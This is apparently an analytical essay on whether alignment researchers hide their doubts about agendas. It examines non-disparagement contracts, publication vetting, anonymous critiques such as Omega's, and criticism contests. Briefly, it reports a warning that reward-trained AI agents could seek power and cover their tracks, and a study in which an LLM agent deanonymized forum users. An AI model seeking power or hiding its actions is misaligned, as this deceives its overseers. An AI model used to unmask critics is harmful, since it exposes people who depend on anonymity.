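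The experience of past critics doesn't settle who is right, because people who expect to lose a lot tend not to become critics. If speaking out would hurt 1% of people with secure jobs and 10% of people without them, and only the secure speak, the record will show a risk of 1%. A newcomer without a secure job who relied on that record would underestimate her own risk by a factor of ten.

Voicing doubts in private is less risky. About ten people contributed to *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of effective altruism from January 2023. They report that each of them had reached most of its criticisms alone before they discovered, by talking, that they weren't "the only one". People who agree enough to write something together are bound to be an unusual group, so this doesn't show how common their doubts were. But these contributors had been wrong to think they were alone, and they found that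 out just by talking to each other.

Secure people may be the least likely to notice that others are holding back. *Speak the truth* describes its writer's repeated surprise at hearing that people were reluctant to voice disagreements, and raises the possibility that the surprise came from assuming others were in the same position. The philosopher who found criticism stressful described how people who control funding can hear frank objections from colleagues who feel safe with them, conclude that everyone feels free to object, and take the silence of the rest as agreement. If that happens in alignment research, the people who decide how much money an agenda gets may be the ones who most underestimate doubts about it.

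## Does working for an AI company keep doubts unspoken?

An AI company can keep its employees' doubts out of public view. Contracts can forbid them to criticise the company, and managers can refuse to approve a paper or an interview. Employees can also keep quiet to protect their pay and shares, or become so loyal to the company that they stop having doubts.

Loyalty can lead an employee to talk herself out of a doubt, which leaves her with nothing to admit, even in an anonymous survey. If most of her colleagues have done the same, the doubt is no longer widely held in private, so their silence is not pluralistic ignorance. Her employer may still have distorted the field's judgement, but telling researchers what their colleagues privately think would not correct it.

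### Contracts that forbid criticism

In May 2024 it became public that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes on his blog, had seen the document. It barred people from criticising OpenAI for life, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

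*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post based on an incomplete list of former staff, estimated that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly said that OpenAI had released them from theirs. Several people on the list had gone on to test or oversee AI systems at Apollo Research and the British and American governments' AI safety institutes.

OpenAI then sent former employees a memo about the agreements. This led to headlines that the company had released them, but a writer quoted in *OpenAI Fallout* suspected that many prominent safety researchers had not received the memo. Anyone still bound by an agreement could not have said that they were.

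Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements and forbidden signers to reveal the clauses. Oliver Habryka disclosed the practice in July 2024. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the clauses conflicted with the company's mission and that it was removing them from its standard agreements. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements were "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a lie. Neel Nanda said his own agreement had very explicitly forbidden him to discuss it, though Anthropic had since released him. It isn't clear how many others signed.

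The secrecy of the contracts may have misled people more than the ban on criticism did, because colleagues who know about a ban can allow for it. Suppose 100 people have left a company and 40 of them think its safety plan won't work. Without contracts, half of the doubters, or 20 people, would say so. If 90 of the 100 have signed and keep their word, only about 4 doubters are free to speak, and 2 of them do. An outsider who knows about the contracts can work back to 40 doubters, but one who doesn't will assume that half have spoken, as usual, and conclude that there are only 4.

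This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people who sign have as many doubts as people who refuse. According to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI after losing trust in its leadership and did not sign the extra confidentiality terms. If the most worried people are the most likely to refuse, the outsider who corrects for the contracts will overestimate the number of doubters.

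The agreements covered criticism of a company rather than of a research agenda. A former OpenAI employee could presumably have argued that RLHF will fail on superhuman systems without disparaging anyone. But when a company has built its safety plan around an agenda, an objection to the agenda can sound like an attack on the company, and someone with millions of dollars at stake may prefer not to risk voicing it. In *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, a lawyer who had read only press reports of the agreement argued that it was almost entirely unenforceable. Even if that is right, few people would want to risk their shares by relying on it.

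Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026, he publicly confirmed for the first time that he had signed the standard agreement, after a reader asked about it under his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). He said he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined the government, and disputed one account of what the agreement meant in law and in practice. For years, people who read his work couldn't know whether he was free to criticise OpenAI, though none of this shows that he was hiding a doubt.

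OpenAI's change of policy makes it possible to test whether the contracts kept former employees from voicing doubts about the company's research. If they did, former employees who had signed should have published more criticism of that research after OpenAI released them, and the increase should have been larger than among those who had never signed. The comparison is necessary because several safety researchers resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, which may have encouraged both groups to speak.

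### Approval of publications

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff there vetted papers for unflattering implications. A commenter who had joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 gave a similar account of that company in 2026, in response to Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?* The commenter recalled that DeepMind checked everything researchers said in public for risks to its reputation as well as for secrets. If the team foresaw a controversy, it refused permission, edited the text or coached the speaker. Researchers who expected questions about existential risk learned to dismiss the idea as science-fiction alarmism and steer the conversation towards health or climate.

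DeepMind's safety researchers could publish more only after months of internal lobbying, and what they then published was mostly positive. The commenter blamed middle managers rather than the company's leaders, saying the managers didn't realise AGI might be near. The commenter also said the restrictions eased as supporting safety work became good for a person's standing.

These rules hid worries about AI in general, not doubts about a particular agenda. But reviewers who want good publicity will find it easier to approve a paper showing that a safety method works than one showing that it fails. Still, they don't block every disappointing result. Google DeepMind later published its own team's failures with sparse autoencoders.

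Researchers can also leave work unpublished for reasons unrelated to doubt. Sam Marks leads Anthropic's team for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. In a reply to Ngo's essay, he said he publishes less than he used to because some of his work is routine and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models. Other work would make models more valuable commercially, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. If his team stops publishing on a method, outsiders can't tell whether it failed or worked so well that Anthropic kept it private.

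### Pay, prestige and changed beliefs

Jan Kulveit, a researcher in the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo that people get almost no credit for harmful things they decide not to do. In early 2023 his group discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. It published nothing about these ideas and worked on other things. He thinks pursuing them might have made the group larger, richer and more famous. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and finding money, although its funding improved in 2026.

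He made a similar point about Kokotajlo, whom many people admire for how he left OpenAI. Someone with even better judgement might never have joined, but few people would have heard of them.

Kulveit doubts that most people can keep turning down money and status for long. He thinks their beliefs gradually shift until the rewarding work seems harmless or even helpful, so they don't knowingly accept a salary to do harm. Intelligent people are no safer, in his view, because they come up with more sophisticated justifications. Another commenter said they could probably earn ten times as much by working on capabilities but would rather not die. Kulveit agreed that some people can keep refusing, and said he knew perhaps tens of them.

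Ngo's account of himself fits Kulveit's description. He writes that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While rereading an old post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. He also remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress towards AGI would be safer because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo avoided considering that Altman might not mean it until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

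It is hard to say whether Ngo had a doubt at that time, because he describes "flinching away" from the thought, which is somewhere between hiding a doubt and not having one. An anonymous survey would probably have recorded him as a supporter of OpenAI's strategy. His vote may also have made another person's criticism look less popular than it was.

To find out whether employment changes beliefs, someone could survey researchers who join a company and people who turned down similar jobs, both at the time of the decision and a few years later. If only those who joined came to favour the company's agenda, the job probably changed their minds. That might be because they learned more about the agenda by working on it, rather than out of loyalty.

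### Ngo on RLHF

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that alignment researchers sped up AI a great deal and that their community was bad at noticing this. His main example is RLHF. Around 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising AI systems too capable for a person to check unaided. They justified RLHF as a first step towards such methods.

At OpenAI, this work led to InstructGPT, a language model trained with RLHF to follow instructions better. Another project, WebGPT, trained a model to browse the internet. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who worked on it, presenting it as alignment research on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. ChatGPT drew on both projects, and its release brought many billions of dollars into AI.

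The other leading companies followed a similar path. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done almost the same work as these researchers. He says the more ambitious methods of supervision mostly never came.

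He attributes the community's failure to object partly to "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" and partly to a habit of assuming good faith. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and adds that he and most other alignment researchers at the company did no better.

Some OpenAI researchers did object inside the company. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the strategy of scaling up language models. An OpenAI researcher, apparently Leo Gao, commented that he had told everyone involved in WebGPT that the argument about honesty was bad. If these accounts are right, colleagues at OpenAI had heard the doubts, and outsiders who saw only the papers were the most likely to overestimate support for the work. Ngo adds in a footnote that he thinks the worst problems arise when a person won't criticise their employer and others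 trust the employer because they don't know this.

Ngo's specific complaint is that people rarely discussed how much RLHF was helping companies build and sell more capable AI. RLHF's expected trouble with superhuman systems was already openly known, as Aschenbrenner had noted in 2023. RLHF's role in helping companies was eventually discussed in public too, when Christiano wrote a defence of his work on RLHF and Habryka published objections to it.

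### The defence of RLHF

In that defence, Christiano argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo replied that people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to those from a model more than 100 times larger that had learned from examples alone. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that training against human raters had probably tuned the smaller model to their tastes. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded in the comments that it might shrink the advantage a lot.

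Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimated AI for longer and progress was slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Ngo finds this too convenient, because people can use the same argument to defend speeding up almost anything. A commenter replied that Ngo had misread the argument, and that Christiano's concern is how fast systems improve once they are close to being dangerous, since that is when researchers and governments can learn most. Starting earlier could make that stage last longer, because less computing power would be available when it arrived.

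Marks thought most of Christiano's arguments had held up, but considered the ones about overhangs weak. He also defended Christiano for testing RLHF before debate between AI systems, because this gave researchers a baseline. If they had started with debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debating had helped or only the human ratings.

When Marks read Ngo's history, he often thought he would have made Christiano's choices himself. He agreed that this should worry him if those choices had made the world worse, but wanted a more careful account of their benefits. Ngo said he couldn't provide one, because nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. His stronger claim was that people had been rationalising. Another commenter thought rationalising explained less than ordinary disagreement, for example over whether AI systems will eventually do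 most alignment research themselves.

The discussion contains some evidence that people outside AI companies also approved of this work. A commenter said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has never worked for an AI company, had praised an early RLHF paper. Someone else corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper on summarising text, mainly because its researchers predicted that the method would break down if pushed too far and then measured when it did. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

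Ngo also retracted a claim that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had been unwilling to hold back a paper showing how predictably language models improve with scale. Commenters reported that the paper went unpublished for about six months, and one had heard that Amodei opposed its release. Ngo explained that he had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as senior author. The essay is therefore much better evidence of Ngo's own fear than of his colleagues' thoughts, and it can't show how many others were afraid.

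### What employees have said openly

Most public criticism from current and former employees is about how companies behave. According to thezvi's *OpenAI: Exodus*, Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and said that it had given his team too few resources, broken its promises of computing power and neglected safety more widely. He objected that OpenAI had done too little alignment research, not that the research wouldn't work. A public letter soon afterwards, described in thezvi's *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, was also about company conduct and called for a way for employees to act when their companies endanger safety.

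In 2026, public protests were still about company strategy rather than research agendas. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch, but a signatory could want companies to slow down and still think highly of every popular agenda. Ngo complained in August that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's decision to start pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Such a resignation would also have been a protest against strategy.

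Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* shows that a formal tie to a company doesn't rule out blunt criticism. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and put that risk at about 15% over three years. He also warned that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. That warning comes closer to doubting a research method, but he was criticising how companies train their products rather than an agenda for making them safe. Commenters thought he had softened his tone because he was becoming a director, though one still found the statement starker than his earlier writing.

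Ngo responded by resigning his membership of Constellation, a hub for AI safety researchers where he considered Christiano the strongest influence. He took the appointment as a commitment not to discuss AI companies honestly. A commenter suggested a division of labour in which some thoughtful people give up their public voice to gain influence inside powerful institutions, while others stay independent. Colleagues who know which people have given up their public voice can avoid taking their silence as agreement.

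Clearer doubts about agendas appeared in the replies to Ngo's essay. The OpenAI researcher who had objected to WebGPT criticised attempts to make models better at conceptual research so that they can help with alignment. He called the case for this "very tenuous", wished that the people doing it would stop, and offered to argue with anyone who disagreed. At least one employee has been willing to criticise a current agenda in public, but he had already published under his own name and told colleagues when he disagreed with them, so a new recruit might find it harder.

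Marks, who also still works for an AI company, claimed that many interpretability researchers consider their own field unhealthy and full of shoddy work and illusory progress. He said this to argue that Ngo trusted interpretability too much, not to reveal a secret. But he was guessing at his peers' beliefs. A survey could check his guess by asking interpretability researchers what they think of the field and what they believe their peers think.

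## Does anonymity bring doubts into the open?

A researcher who fears for her grant, job or friendships can still voice a doubt if nobody can trace it to her. She can send it privately to the person it concerns, post it publicly under an invented name, or pass it to someone who will publish it under their own name. Each option gives her some protection, but other doubters learn that they aren't alone only if they can read what she wrote.

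### Private feedback forms

Some people in the field invite anonymous criticism of themselves. They can use Admonymous, a website that forwards unsigned messages to its users, or link to a form on their profile. One member of the Alignment Forum asks for feedback of any kind, including arguments that a post did more harm than good. In 2023 Redwood Research also had an anonymous form, open to anyone, for comments on its work, and Constellation, the shared office that Redwood then ran, had one for its members. Sam McCandlish mentioned in a reply on *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. An employee who thinks Anthropic follows the policy but has lost faith in interpretability would have nothing to report there.

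Suppose that 12 of the 40 people who know a team's work well think its method is failing, and all 12 tell the team leader through an anonymous form. She learns that the doubt is common, unless she suspects that one person sent all 12 messages. The other 28 don't learn about the doubts, and each of the 12 may still think no one else shares theirs. If she drops the project, outsiders may attribute the decision to a new result or a lack of money. She could correct everyone else's misperception by publishing the number of messages, but she has little reason to publicize that 12 colleagues think her project is failing.

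Even if a form records no names, details in a message can identify its sender. Redwood had about ten researchers in early 2023, so a message that mentioned a particular meeting might have had only three or four possible senders. A cautious sender leaves such details out, which makes the criticism harder to act on.

### Omega and Redwood Research

The best-documented case of anonymous public criticism in alignment research began in March 2023, when a group calling itself Omega posted a critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its two main authors were an AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They planned a series on organisations that had received more than $10 million a year but little outside scrutiny. Omega later explained that newcomers tend to choose employers by prominence because most criticism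 of these organisations stays in private conversations that junior people don't hear.

The people behind Omega thought signing their names would be professionally unwise, and said they were giving up credit to avoid retaliation. They sent Redwood a draft of the critique, corrected it in response, and invited Redwood to reply in the comments. They also linked to a form for anonymous contributions, which they promised to post under the critique. One contributor claimed that unused servers had run up bills of more than $10,000. Writing the critique took at least 50 hours, and replying to comments took at least 10 more.

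Redwood had received just over $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy, and had spent about a third on Constellation. Omega doubted that Redwood's research justified the rest of the money. One of Redwood's first big projects was adversarial training, in which researchers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. Redwood had hoped to build a system that would never write a passage in which someone gets hurt, but the system still failed on randomly chosen prompts. Omega called this unsurprising because other researchers had tried for almost a decade, without success, to defend models against inputs chosen to make them fail. Omega argued that more senior staff and a more thorough literature review could have saved much of the time and money.

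Omega made a similar complaint about interpretability. Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its methods, apparently with too few mentors, and planned to continue the agenda for no more than about six months. Much of Redwood's research was unpublished, which made it hard for outsiders to judge. Omega estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group at Berkeley, but did not think it produced 3.5 times as much.

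Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, thanked the critics and said he shared many of their concerns. He thought Redwood's most important mistake had been growing too quickly. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times, and he now thought he should have listened. But he denied that Redwood had been ignorant of earlier work on adversarial training, saying it had read the literature and consulted experts before it began. He also thought Omega had undervalued causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing interpretability explanations. He didn't address the lack of senior staff or the personal ties Omega had described between Redwood and its main funder.

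The person who could act on the doubt about Redwood's growth had therefore heard it long before Omega wrote its critique. The critique made the doubt public and gave Thomas an occasion to admit the mistake openly.

Other people added criticisms under their own names in the discussion. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, defended its ambitions but said he was disappointed that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded some academics he considered obvious choices. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the organization had been slow to contact people Steinhardt had recommended and planned to talk to several of them in the next few months.

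An anonymous commenter who described an awful time working at Redwood took some comfort from learning through the discussion that several others had reported similar experiences. The forum's moderators added a warning that anyone can create an anonymous account and post uncorroborated claims. If the comment was genuine, Omega had corrected one person's mistaken belief about former colleagues, though the belief was about working conditions rather than research.

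### Conjecture and the end of the series

In June 2023 Omega criticised Conjecture, a London alignment company that had raised about $10 million, mostly from venture capitalists. Omega called Conjecture's research low-quality, said the company had grown too quickly, and questioned its chief executive's trustworthiness, based partly on accounts from people it couldn't name. Conjecture called the draft a "hit piece". It said that parts were inaccurate or out of date, and that it couldn't properly answer accounts of private conversations when the details were obscured.

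Readers were also more hostile to this critique than to the first. Some thought Omega sounded far more certain than its evidence allowed, and Omega revised its advice about working at Conjecture in response. Another reader strongly disagreed with much of the critique but said he had been considering a post about his own substantial concerns about the company. Omega's critique prompted him to mention those concerns, but he did not describe them.

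The non-technical author wrote that the reception had been hard to take, and suspected that people would have phrased some comments differently if the authors had used their names. The work had taken many weekends. Omega wanted more technical contributors but struggled to recruit people for unpaid, anonymous work that was likely to attract hostility.

Omega published an introduction to the series in July 2023 and planned critiques of Anthropic, Constellation and Open Philanthropy. Omega then announced a "short break" from the series, and a reader later was sorry it had not continued. In July 2026 the introduction was still at the top of the posts on Omega's LessWrong account, and the planned critiques seem never to have appeared. Anonymity may have protected the authors' careers, but it didn't make the work smaller or less unpleasant, and it kept them from getting any credit.

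### Whether readers can trust an unsigned critique

*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to Omega on the same forum, objects that readers couldn't check the critics' conflicts of interest. Omega had warned readers that it might be biased or have something to gain, but gave no details. An employee of a rival organisation could have written the same critiques to attract Redwood's donors or recruits. The post also appeals to the right to face one's accuser, and says Omega's approach is obviously open to abuse. It accepts that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowers, but proposes that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations check anonymous critics' credentials, funding and biases.

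The person who wrote this was also anonymous. They said they didn't work for, fund or have close ties to anyone at the organisations concerned. Readers had to take this on trust, though the writer offered to submit to checks if the forum introduced any. A commenter thought that if people needed a throwaway account even to criticise Omega, fear of speaking openly must be stronger than the commenter had expected. But some people use throwaway accounts out of habit or to avoid an argument. If readers treat every such account as a sign of danger, they may overestimate the risk of speaking under their own names.

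Omega defended its anonymity by arguing that its criticisms could stand without appeal to its authors' positions. This works well for claims about public facts. Anyone could look up Redwood's grants, and whether the adversarial training project had failed didn't depend on who Omega was. It also works for technical arguments when qualified people take part, because they can assess an argument without knowing who made it. Omega had supported its case with results from image recognition. A commenter pointed out that earlier work on language models was a better comparison, and someone who had worked on Redwood's project agreed. That person had needed special tools to fool Redwood's model, but had fooled a comparable one from Meta by hand in about ten minutes.

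Judgements of research quality are harder to check. An experienced researcher can read Conjecture's posts and decide whether Omega was fair, but a student choosing an employer has to rely on someone else's opinion and can give little weight to a stranger's. Omega wrote the series partly for such newcomers. A lasting pseudonym can earn some trust, though. Someone at Manifund asked Omega for its view of Apollo Research while deciding on a funding request.

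The defence fails for reports of private conversations. Omega said that more than ten people, five of them members of Constellation, had described pressure to conform or defer there, for example in lunchtime conversations. Omega linked this pressure to what people thought funders and senior leaders wanted. If true, this would be direct evidence of the self-censorship that can lead to pluralistic ignorance. But readers couldn't tell how many people Omega had asked, or whether those who complained had influenced one another. One commenter called the claim too broad to mean anything, and a researcher who had used the office said she had never felt she had to defer. Omega then added detail but conceded that the claim was still vague.

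An accused organisation can also explain itself better when it knows which case the critic means. One commenter had learned from an automated email that Redwood was ending a short contract early, then asked staff about it and got no answer. After talking to Buck Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, the commenter attributed the episode to poor communication. Redwood couldn't have that conversation with Omega's unnamed sources.

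A conflict of interest matters even if every claim is true, because a critic chooses which claims to make. Omega compared Redwood's best papers with examples it admitted were "cherry-picked" from the best of academic and independent research. Readers could check the quality of each paper but not whether the authors had a private reason to choose that comparison.

### How a name gets out

A website may accidentally reveal an anonymous critic's name. *There is an “exploit” against anonymity on LessWrong* describes how someone anonymously criticised a popular post and the post's author then revealed the critic's name. The post's author very likely found the name by sending a simple query to the site's software, which hid it on the page but still supplied it to anyone who knew how to request it.

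Critics can also reveal who they are through what they write, and AI has made it cheaper to identify them this way. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of posts by 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. An AI agent with web search identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. In a second test, the agent correctly identified an estimated 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their work.

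The first result probably overstates the danger to a careful critic, because people who link to their real names haven't tried to hide. But Lermen and colleagues point out that fewer candidates make a person easier to identify, and alignment research is a small field whose members publish a lot under their own names. Suppose an anonymous critic is one of 300 researchers. If she mentions having more than four years' experience, and a quarter of the field has that much, 75 candidates remain. If she also describes an office where a fifth of those 75 have worked, 15 remain. Staying anonymous can therefore force critics to leave out their best evidence. Omega often left out things its own authors had seen, because citing themselves as the source might have revealed who they were.

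The risk of exposure affects whether a pseudonym is worth using. For the researcher who saw a 3% chance that a signed critique would shut her out of the field, the expected loss was about 10 weeks' work, including two weeks of writing. If a pseudonym leaves only a 10% chance that people identify her, the expected loss falls to under 3 weeks. If better tools raise that chance to 50%, it is nearly 6 weeks. These estimates assume that exposure would hurt her no more than signing would have, but it could hurt her more if colleagues resented the concealment.

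### Named intermediaries

A trusted person can publish a doubt without revealing whose it is. The journalists at Transformer brought academics' criticisms of the AI safety community to a wider audience, but academics who let a journalist name them aren't protected. An intermediary who keeps names secret can protect her sources while still confirming that they work on interpretability, asking about their conflicts of interest, and making sure she hasn't counted anyone twice.

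When a writer reports doubts from unnamed researchers, readers can't tell how common those doubts are unless she also reports how many people she asked and how she chose them. "Six interpretability researchers told me the agenda is failing" could mean six of the seven people she asked or six of sixty. Asking everyone in a defined group would be close to running an anonymous survey.

Omega did some of this work itself by collecting accounts from Redwood's current and former staff. But Omega was anonymous too, so readers had to trust two layers of people they couldn't identify. The panel proposed in *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* would remove one of those layers. Choosing the panel would be difficult because funders, researchers and their friends overlap in this field, and a critic of Open Philanthropy might not want to reveal herself to anyone who depends on its grants.

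Scientific conferences already use a similar arrangement for individual papers. Authors don't know who reviewed their work, but the area chair who handles the paper does. The chair also asks reviewers for their opinions, so criticism doesn't come only from people angry or confident enough to volunteer it. But a reviewer can think a paper on interpretability is sound without believing that interpretability will make AI safe, and the review form may not include a question about the broader agenda.

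An intermediary also holds a list of names that someone else can steal. In November 2025, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, learned of a bug in the reviewing platform OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (ICLR, 2025). Someone collected the details of more than 10,000 submissions, about 45% of the total, and circulated them online. One person posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed some reviewers and offered bribes to others. ICLR reassigned every paper to a new area chair and returned the reviews to their pre-discussion state, but it couldn't make the reviewers anonymous again.

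### Whether anonymous criticism has changed any research

There is no clear case of anonymous criticism leading an alignment team to change its agenda. Redwood had already largely abandoned its original adversarial training project and was moving away from interpretability when Omega wrote its critique. Thomas's reply drew on notes he had made over the previous few months, so at least some of his regrets predated the critique. Open Philanthropy's grantmaker promised to contact more academics, but was responding to a complaint that Steinhardt had signed with his own name, and may have planned to contact them anyway.

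Omega's own opinions changed more visibly. After Steinhardt argued that Shlegeris was a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning, some contributors said they now thought better of Shlegeris. Steinhardt also pointed out that people can call almost any ambitious project doomed once it has failed, and that colleagues had advised him against several of his own most successful projects. Omega then clarified that it objected to how Redwood had carried out the adversarial training project, not to the choice of problem.

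No anonymous critique on the scale of Omega's seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026 for any alignment agenda, although comment threads may contain shorter ones. The most prominent critics of those years used their names. Nanda's team signed its case against sparse autoencoders, and Ngo signed *What just happened?*, which argues that the field can no longer assume alignment research is good for the world. Nanda and Ngo were both already well known.

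Private feedback may have changed more decisions than public posts, because a team can act on it without admitting a mistake. Recipients could check by comparing the dates of anonymous messages with the dates of their decisions. Matching dates could be a coincidence, so a funder could also collect anonymous comments on twenty research plans, send ten randomly chosen teams their comments immediately, and hold back the rest for three months. If the first ten teams revised their plans more often during that time, the comments probably caused the difference.

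## Do criticism contests surface doubts that would otherwise stay hidden?

A criticism contest pays people to write down their doubts and shows them that somebody wants to read those doubts. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) offered $100,000 for criticism of effective altruism. They gave pluralistic ignorance as one reason, because they thought people underestimated how sceptical others, including experts, were about some claims. Two funders then announced contests about AI, but one funder went bankrupt before it could pay. The two contests that paid out drew 476 entries, but none of the public winning entries was mainly about a technical alignment agenda.

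### What a prize changes

The 2022 contest eventually paid $120,000 in prizes and drew 341 entries, an average of about $350 per entry. Open Philanthropy's contest the next year paid $225,000 and drew 135 entries, an average of about $1,670. Most entrants got nothing, and few people would write a long critique for that money alone.

The invitation to criticize may matter more than the money. The researcher who saw a 3% chance that a signed critique would shut her out of the field faced an expected loss of about 10 weeks' work. If she earns $1,670 a week, the average payment from the more generous contest reduces that loss to about 9 weeks. If the invitation convinces her that the risk is only 1%, her expected loss roughly halves even without a payment. But a sponsor can promise only its own goodwill, and an interpretability team could still pass over an applicant who had won a prize for attacking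 its agenda.

A contest also gives critics an excuse to speak, because someone who attacks a friend's research unprompted may seem to hold a grudge, while an entrant can say she was responding to a call. Vaintrob and colleagues invited "red teaming", in which a writer makes the strongest reasonable case against something regardless of her own opinion, and asked writers to say when they were doing this. A doubter could therefore present her real opinion as an exercise. Readers would get her argument without learning that she believed it, so they would still underestimate how many colleagues had doubts.

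Prizes can also give people a reason to hold information back. A commenter on *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2022) said that one of their posts would almost certainly not exist without a prize or some other payment. When another contest came along, the same person noticed that keeping some information secret would make their entry look more original, but they published the information anyway.

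### The 2022 contest

The Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX, funded the contest. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Effective Altruism Forum, helped to organise it. Entrants could post on the forum, anonymously if they liked, or submit their work through a form. Of the ten judges that Vaintrob and colleagues announced, five worked for the Centre or a funder, or sat on the Centre's board. No judge could veto a winner, and judges with a conflict of interest were expected to stand aside.

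The judges don't seem to have protected their own employers. They gave $5,000 to a critique of the Centre's work and another $5,000 to Nuño Sempere's review of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants, although Open Philanthropy's chief of staff was on the panel. They also gave $1,000 to *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, in which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the organisers for paying for public criticism but asked readers to notice which kinds the organisers were discouraging.

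Three of the 31 winning entries came from people who withheld their names. One criticised the Centre, one criticised a charity evaluator, and one criticised how effective altruist organisations hire senior operations staff. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, but they fit Ozzie Gooen's impression that criticising organisations is harder than criticising ideas.

The contest did less to expose problems with its own sponsor. One entry warned that Bankman-Fried's donations gave effective altruists a conflict of interest. It won no prize, though a judge later listed it among other entries worth attention. When the results came out, a reader complained that effective altruists showed little interest in where Bankman-Fried's wealth came from. FTX went bankrupt that November. About nine in ten entries lost, so this loss is little evidence of bias, but the organisers had hoped to reward this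 kind of uncomfortable question.

### The two contests about AI

In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20%. He also gave a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of AGI, with catastrophic results, if it were developed by 2070. Anyone who moved the 15% estimate below 7% or above 35% would win $500,000.

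Beckstead accepted that entrants might not trust the fund to judge them, because it had spent tens of millions of dollars on this area and might not want to admit a mistake. He planned for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, to review some of the entries independently. If they thought the fund had wrongly refused someone a prize, that person could still win money. This plan was never tested, because FTX collapsed before the deadline and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

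Beckstead had also said that the fund might be right about AI's importance but working on "entirely different aspects of the problem" from the ones that mattered. A commenter pointed out that nobody could win a prize for showing this. Beckstead replied that the fund had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly.

The same commenter noted that the fund's priorities also depended on how hard alignment was to solve. Money spent on alignment would do a tenth as much good if the chance of catastrophe fell from 15% to 1.5%, or if solving alignment cost ten times as much as the fund expected. The commenter thought it would be much easier to change the fund's mind about the cost, but the prizes covered only the probabilities. Doubts about an agenda are usually doubts about whether it can solve the problem, so the prizes didn't directly cover them either. A critic could have argued that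 RLHF was so sure to fail that catastrophe was more than 35% likely, but someone who merely thought that interpretability received too much money could not have entered that argument.

Open Philanthropy (2023) asked similar questions in its own contest. Entrants had to address either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were Open Philanthropy employees whose own estimates of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't write to please a particular judge. Entrants had less protection. Graders didn't see entrants' names in the first round, but that round only removed entries that weren't in good faith. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) names all eight people behind the six winning entries.

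### What the winners criticised

| | Effective altruism contest, 2022 | Future Fund prize, 2022 | Open Philanthropy contest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid | $120,000 | Probably none | $225,000 |
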